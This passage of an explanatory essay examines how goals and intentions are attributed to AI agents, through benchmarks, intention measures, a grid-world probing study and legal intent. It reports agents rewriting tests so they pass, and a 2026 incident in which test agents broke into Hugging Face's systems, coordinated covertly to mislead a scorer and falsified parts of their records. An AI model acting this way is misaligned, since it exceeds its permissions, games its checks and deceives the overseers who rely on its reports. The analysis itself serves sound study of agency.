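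The agents mostly acted without looking first, and most failed runs ended when an agent tried something that the situation did not allow. Adding a memory for the agent's reflections on earlier attempts, or a separate critic, did not improve on the simplest design, ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting. In the offline version, some methods seemed to help some models, but none of the gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

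These figures probably understate how well agents recover from mistakes, because a single impermissible action ended the run. The delivery agent, by contrast, was able to try again after its first repair was incomplete. The experiment mainly measures whether agents check before they act, which matters most when an action is hard to undo. It also covered only four models, including the old, small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Success varied more between models than between methods, so the results may not hold for the most capable systems now available.

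The agents did worst on tasks that had no solution, recognising them as unsolvable in fewer than 10 per cent of runs. They almost never gave up on a solvable task. Their persistence on unsolvable tasks may come from misjudging the situation rather than from excessive commitment. On Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent should keep a persistent goal until it *believes* that the goal is impossible, so an agent that never forms this belief doesn't break the rule by carrying on.

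### Losing the goal

An agent can also fail to stick to its goal. Perrier and Bennett describe two ways this could happen over a long task. Shortening or rearranging the record of earlier steps may make the agent lose or reverse a decision. Even if the record is complete, each part of it may influence the model less as the text grows, and small changes in wording can alter what the model does. Perrier and Bennett base their argument on how language models work, and they call for measuring such properties before, during and after an agent's deployment. Their argument is a reason to expect drift, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often drift occurs.

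In the delivery example, the programmer asked the agent not to change the tests. After several hundred steps, the surrounding program might shorten the record and drop this request. The agent could then rewrite the discount test so that it passed, and nothing it read would show that it had done anything wrong. If the request was still in the record but had too little influence, the agent might make the same edit, but checking the edit against the record could reveal the mistake.

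The second case resembles a habit intrusion, such as washing one's hands instead of a dish, where the person still has the original intention and will probably notice the mistake. In the first case, the agent has no reminder left to notice. The first case isn't reconsideration in Bratman's sense either, because the agent has not reopened the question of whether it may change the tests. The surrounding program could prevent this by storing the request separately and repeating it before every action, but then the program would be keeping the goal stable, not the model.

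## Attributing intentions and goals to AI agents

Someone watching the agent repair the shop's software might say that it was trying to make the tests pass. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that AI researchers often describe systems as agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. The remark about the repair could therefore mean any of these:

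- *The agent behaves as if it had the goal.* If we suppose that it wants all 40 tests to pass, we can predict what it does.
- *A state that represents the goal controls its behaviour.* Something in the activations, the written plan or the surrounding program stands for passing the tests, and the agent's edits depend on it.
- *The agent acts intentionally.* It repairs the software on purpose, in the sense in which Ruth opens the door on purpose.

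A marble in a bowl behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom, but nothing in it represents the bottom. A thermostat's setting controls the heating, but hardly anyone thinks the thermostat heats the room intentionally. A state that represents a goal can also control an agent whose behaviour is too clumsy to reveal the goal. Evidence that a system behaves as if it had a goal, that a state representing the goal controls it, or that it acts intentionally may therefore do little to support the other two claims.

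| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could mislead us |
|---|---|---|
| It behaves as if it had the goal | In varied situations, its choices make the outcome likelier than the alternatives would | Another goal calls for the same choices |
| A state representing the goal controls it | Changing that state, and nothing else, changes what the agent corrects towards | Researchers can read the state, but the agent doesn't use it |
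| It acts intentionally | The controlling state also does the other things an intention does, such as ruling out conflicting plans | Philosophers disagree about what those things are |

### How close the agent comes to the best it could do

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, proposed a way to measure the evidence that an agent was aiming at an outcome. They model its surroundings as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to one situation or another. From this they calculate the highest and lowest chance of the outcome that any policy could achieve. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation. The *intention quotient* locates the agent's own policy between the two:

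intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose the Tileworld robot is near the eastern hole. The policy most likely to fill the hole would succeed with probability 0.9, since the hole might vanish first. The policy least likely to fill it would still knock a tile in by accident with probability 0.1. The robot's actual policy fills the hole with probability 0.8. The quotient is (0.8 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, so the robot is doing most of what it could do to fill the hole.

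The denominator, 0.8, is the *scope of agency*, or how much difference the robot's choices can make. Suppose that a little later the tile is sliding into the hole, and the lowest, highest and actual chances are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.91. The quotient is only 0.2, but this means little, because the robot can change the chance by at most 0.05. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore weight each quotient by the scope of agency. For these two moments the weighted average is (0.7 + 0.01) / 0.85, or about 0.84, whereas the simple average would be 0.54.

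In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) applies the measure to a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian near a crossing. A parked truck blocks the view, and a puddle has made the road slippery. He counts a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence that the car intended the collision and one of at most 0.25 as evidence that it did not, provided the average scope of agency is at least 0.5. In the accident, the quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18. The car could have done little to change what happened, so the record of the accident was not enough to determine whether it intended the collision.

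He then varied the circumstances, for example by removing the truck or making the road drier or the pedestrian bolder. With 20 such variants added to the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope of agency reached 0.50, enough for a verdict of intentional behaviour. The verdict was correct, since he had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. A cautious car scored 0.14. A reckless car, which ignored the pedestrian, still scored 0.53 after 100 versions of the scenario, so the method gave no verdict. The three cars could not be distinguished with any confidence from the original accident alone.

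The experiment shows that the method can recover goals that a programmer built into an agent. As Cano Córdoba acknowledges, a fuller validation would compare its results with people's judgments about the same agents. The method also needs an accurate model of the surroundings and doesn't account for the agent's beliefs. In his own example, a car's camera misreads speed limits of 30 as 80. The car speeds up whenever it enters a slow zone, and the measure counts this as evidence that the car intends to break the limit, although it is trying to obey. He replies that for other road users the fault is as systematic as an intention would be. That seems a good reason to hold the manufacturer responsible, but a poor basis for predicting what the car would do after the camera was repaired.

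Cano Córdoba's definition of commitment has the same limitation. In this definition, an agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is neither almost certain nor almost impossible. This resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, except that the formula uses the outcome's real chances rather than the agent's beliefs about them. An agent that gave up because it wrongly thought the hole had vanished would therefore count as uncommitted.

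### Reasons and side effects

The quotient also fails to distinguish an agent's goals from the side effects of pursuing them. Bratman's marathon runner does not aim to wear down his sneakers, but his quotient for doing so would be close to 1, because by running a marathon he does almost everything he could to wear them down.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a causal definition that avoids this problem. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by doing one thing if some alternative would have been just as good for it, had the alternative been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth £10,000 to him and the garage £4,000, so that the fire leaves him £6,000 better off. The comparisons are:

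- With the payment guaranteed, leaving the garage alone is worth £10,000, which is at least £6,000. Bob intended to get the payment.
- With the destruction of the car guaranteed, leaving the garage alone is worth nothing to him, which is less than £6,000. Bob did not intend to destroy the car.

Sometimes no single outcome is enough reason to act. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, but she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore allow an agent to intend a set of outcomes together. They require the set to be as small as possible, which excludes side effects that gave Alice no reason to donate, such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

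This definition concerns the intention *with which* an agent acts, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from intentional action, intentions for the future and intentions as mental states. In Bratman's linked video games, the player would have won his reward without playing if hits had been guaranteed, so on this definition he intends to hit target 1 in the cases where he does hit it. Bratman denies that the player intends this, so an agent could meet the causal definition and still lack what Bratman means by an intention.

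### Changing the task to see what the agent restores

Applying the definition directly requires knowing what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies on behaviour alone, in which an observer fixes an outcome in advance and watches whether the agent changes course. The two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for it and changes course only when it gains by doing so.

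Ward and colleagues illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In one experiment, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Running to the end and getting the coin then required the same moves, so the agent's successes could not show which it was aiming at. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, at least on its own, the agent's reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

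A second way to test what an agent is aiming at is to disrupt its progress and see what outcome it works back towards. For example, the agent repairing the delivery charges might come across a faulty software test that passes only if the charge on a £60 order is £5. An agent aiming only to pass the tests would change the software to produce that charge, whereas one aiming at correct charges would tell the programmer that the test was wrong. Or, once all the tests pass, somebody might introduce an error for an amount that no test covers. Only an agent aiming at correct charges would have a reason to fix it.

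If the agent reported the faulty test and repaired the untested error, we could rule out the goal of merely passing the tests. But it might still be aiming at the programmer's approval, which would normally require the same corrections. To tell whether it was aiming at approval or correctness, we would need a case in which the programmer would approve of the wrong charge. Each disturbance rules out some goals, but an unlimited number of others will still fit every case anyone has tried. It is still reasonable to prefer a simple goal that fits the agent's behavior across many varied disturbances to a contrived one that fits only because someone designed it to.

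A disturbance can also change more than the observer meant it to. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, which he named, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped helping once his knowledge was guaranteed. But naming the explosive may have changed the model's picture of the situation, if it had not recognised what the instructions were for. Or it may have changed the weight of the model's goals, so that being harmless outweighed being helpful. Neither explanation supports the conclusion that GPT-4 intended to teach him.

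Even a clean result doesn't show which state is in control. Ward and colleagues recognise that their behavioural definition may apply to any system that adapts when its surroundings change, which would include a thermostat. When a hand returns to its path after a knock, something must be supplying the reference state, but researchers have to look inside the system to find out what it is and where.

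### A language model finds its way across a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined tests of behaviour with readings of a model's activations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move one square at a time towards a goal on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, some open and some like mazes. The model received the whole grid as text. They could calculate the best moves, so they knew when the model made a poor one.

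The model made optimal moves 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. The share was 100 per cent on open grids and 66.6 per cent on the most maze-like ones. These errors might come from lack of skill rather than lack of a goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore rotated and reflected the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as moving towards the top right.

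When the model needed a key to unlock a door on its way, it succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its poor moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key, it collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key (71.4 against 75.5 per cent). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. If so, the model was trying to reach the goal, but that intention alone doesn't explain its moves.

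The researchers trained small networks, called probes, to predict what was on each square from the model's activations. The better kind of probe was right for about 70 per cent of squares. It located walls imprecisely, but even on the largest grids its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average. After the model had written out its reasoning, the probes identified fewer squares correctly (60 per cent instead of 75) but were better at predicting the model's next move. They were right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent before the reasoning and 25 per cent by guessing.

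These maps offer another explanation of the errors. A poor move on the real grid may be a good move on the grid as the model represents it, just as Ruth's wrong turn made sense given where she thought the office was. On average, 57.9 per cent of the poor moves were optimal on the map that the probes recovered. But a fair share of mistakes would fit even an inaccurate map by chance, because two of the four possible moves are optimal when the goal lies diagonally across open ground. On the smaller grids, the real grid also predicted the model's moves somewhat better than the recovered map did. The researchers attribute this to picking a single location for the agent and the goal when the model's representation was blurred. When they allowed several candidate locations, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did, though allowing more candidates makes a match easier.

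The study is weakest on whether the map controls the behaviour. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. Replacing every layer at the description of the grid comes close to showing the model a different grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer comes close to choosing the answer for it. Neither isolates a representation of the goal. By contrast, when researchers suppressed Claude's representation of "rabbit" as it wrote a couplet, they could change how the line ended. The grid-world results support the claim that the model behaves as if it had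 the goal, and show that it represents where the goal is, but Arghal and colleagues leave open whether that representation causes the behaviour.

### Whether language models have intentions

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) whether folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, is true of language models. They argue that the models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether they have stable dispositions to act. The grid-world study gives mixed evidence about these dispositions. The model kept heading for the goal when the grid was turned around, but a useless key could divert it.

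Keshet (2026) argues that language models do not have intentions because they lack commitment and do not attribute actions to themselves. Williams also found the evidence weakest for commitment. But the surrounding program can keep a decision stable, so the larger agent that includes the model might have intentions even if the model does not. Someone who thinks that an intention must belong to whatever does the reasoning will not accept this. People also use diaries and shopping lists to keep to their plans, which makes the idea less odd, although a person can usually say why she wrote the list.

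The experiment in which models disowned inserted words suggests that some models can distinguish their own output from someone else's, though unreliably. Anscombe's followers would say that intention requires this kind of self-attribution, but Bratman's account does not obviously require a planner to think of its actions as its own.

Others, such as Murray Shanahan, whom Ward and colleagues cite, warn against describing AI systems with words such as "believes" and "intends". Ward and colleagues also quote a more cautious description, that a system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive", but object that its meaning is unclear. Their own definition is meant to make claims about AI intentions testable. That is an improvement, though people can still disagree about whether a system that passes a precise behavioural test has an intention.

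Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, set that disagreement aside. They use "functional intentionality" for a pattern of behaviour and claim nothing about consciousness or moral agency. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features:

- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable objective;
- foresight of later consequences;
- volition, meaning that it starts things without being prompted;
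- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions;
- coherence between its means and its ends.

The average of the five scores places the system at one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer human oversight. In an imagined example, a program that drafts and revises contracts averages about 3.0, which puts it on the second-highest level, so a lawyer should have to approve its important clauses. Because these features depend on how developers build a system, developers can also reduce them. Giving the system less memory would weaken its commitment to earlier plans, and restricting what it may start on its own would reduce its volition.

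Averaging loses information that matters here. A system that scores 3 on every feature averages 3.0, and so does one that scores 4 for purpose, volition and commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight. The second would pursue its plans tenaciously without foreseeing the consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend different restrictions for different profiles, so the separate scores are probably more useful than the level. They also say that nobody has yet validated the test, and that a system might behave differently under evaluation and in use.

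Their approach works for deciding how much to supervise a system. It is compatible with denying that language models have intentions, because it uses "intention" for something a system could have without meeting Bratman's or Anscombe's conditions.

### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test that would be scored automatically. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines, among other things, why they did it. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

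METR concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Its evidence includes about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that they had exchanged even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

The inference is based on what the agents already had and what they believed. They had found a way to produce the answers themselves, so they had little to gain by stealing them. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers and would disqualify them for cheating. Because of an unintended fault in the test, many of the agents had tasks that could not be done in the permitted way. They still lacked information about the scorer, and the attack grew out of joint projects to mislead it.

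Ward and colleagues make this kind of reasoning precise. The agents would still have had a reason to attack if they had been guaranteed the answers, but not if they had been guaranteed knowledge of the scorer. One could check this by running similar agents in a securely isolated copy of the test and telling some of them how the scorer worked.

The case also shows why a measure that ignores agents' beliefs can mislead. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were worried about, so the answers they already had would have passed. Holding back those answers to look for clues made sense given what the agents believed, but comparing their behavior with the best policy in the real situation would make them appear to be making little effort to pass.

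The records have limits as evidence of motive. METR's data missed a small part of the activity, and the investigators delegated much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents because there was so much to read. Some of the agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of their own records, which METR found in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where it says otherwise. Written reasoning can also fail to reflect what drives a model, but the conclusion here also rests on messages containing instructions that other agents read and acted on. In 9 of 30 runs that METR sampled at random, the agent had received an assignment traceable to one coordinating agent.

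A single motive also cannot explain what all the agents did. About 1,200 agents used the shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, one agent refused to take part after reasoning that another agent's actions were malicious. Some agents put their own results at risk by running experiments to gather information for the rest. This may be weak evidence of loyalty to the group, even though it looks like working for a group goal, because METR reports that agents that already expected disqualification, and so had less to lose, sometimes did this.

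METR's findings make it reasonable to say that many of the agents behaved as if they wanted to understand the scorer, and that shared written plans helped direct them. The findings do not identify a state inside the model that controlled this behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to answer, including whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Investigators can answer the first question only in part from a record of what the agents did, because it concerns what the agents' goals would have led them to do in other circumstances.

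### What depends on the attribution

Knowing that a system behaves as if it had a certain goal is often enough to predict what it will do in familiar conditions. You could predict the CoinRun agent's moves by supposing that it wanted the coin, but only as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level. Predicting behaviour in new conditions requires some knowledge of what controls it. This knowledge matters most if a system behaves well under evaluation because doing so serves some other goal. Arghal and colleagues give this possibility as a reason not to rely on behaviour alone.

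Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts use intent to decide whether a contract binds, who is to blame and who should bear a risk. For these purposes, courts infer intent from conduct, impute it from one party to another and sometimes treat it as a fiction, so legal intent has never been a simple report on someone's inner states. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay separate three matters: whether something is a legal person, how the law assigns intent and responsibility, and how liability, regulation and insurance work in practice. A court could thus treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular rule, and hold a person or company responsible for it, without treating the system as a person. Gervais and Nay think this achieves the practical aims of proposals for AI personhood without granting AI systems consciousness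 or moral standing.

If they are right, a court can proceed before philosophers agree about Bratman, but it must decide which kind of intent a rule requires. Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car in the sense that Ward and colleagues define, but they point out that there is also *indirect* intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. The standard of proof also matters. Cano Córdoba suggests setting higher thresholds for the intention quotient where the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt than where it requires only that something be more likely than not. The METR records are also relevant to what the agents knew, since some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

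Chiappetta and Mahari are less confident that existing law is adequate. When harm results from a chain of actions that nobody specified, the developer may lack the state of mind that a rule requires, the user may be too far removed from the decisions, and the system cannot bear legal duties. Gervais and Nay's approach is meant for this situation. Its success will depend on whether courts can say in advance whom the system's conduct makes responsible. Otherwise a company might avoid blame by saying that the program decided for itself.

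People also use agency to argue for moral status. If a system has goals, then frustrating them may be bad for it, and if things can be bad for it, we may have duties towards it. The first step is doubtful. The CoinRun agent behaved as if it had the goal of reaching the end of the level, but it is hard to believe that stopping the agent harmed it. Finding a state that controls the behaviour does not obviously strengthen the argument, since a thermostat has one too.

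An agent with its own plans and commitments would have a stronger claim to moral status. But a company can also make plans, abandon them and answer for them in court, and few people think that blocking a merger wrongs the company in addition to the people in it. The company doesn't seem to experience the outcome. If moral status requires experience, then even good evidence that an agent has goals doesn't show that it has moral status. Anyone who thinks that having one's own aims is enough would have to explain why the company's aims don't count.
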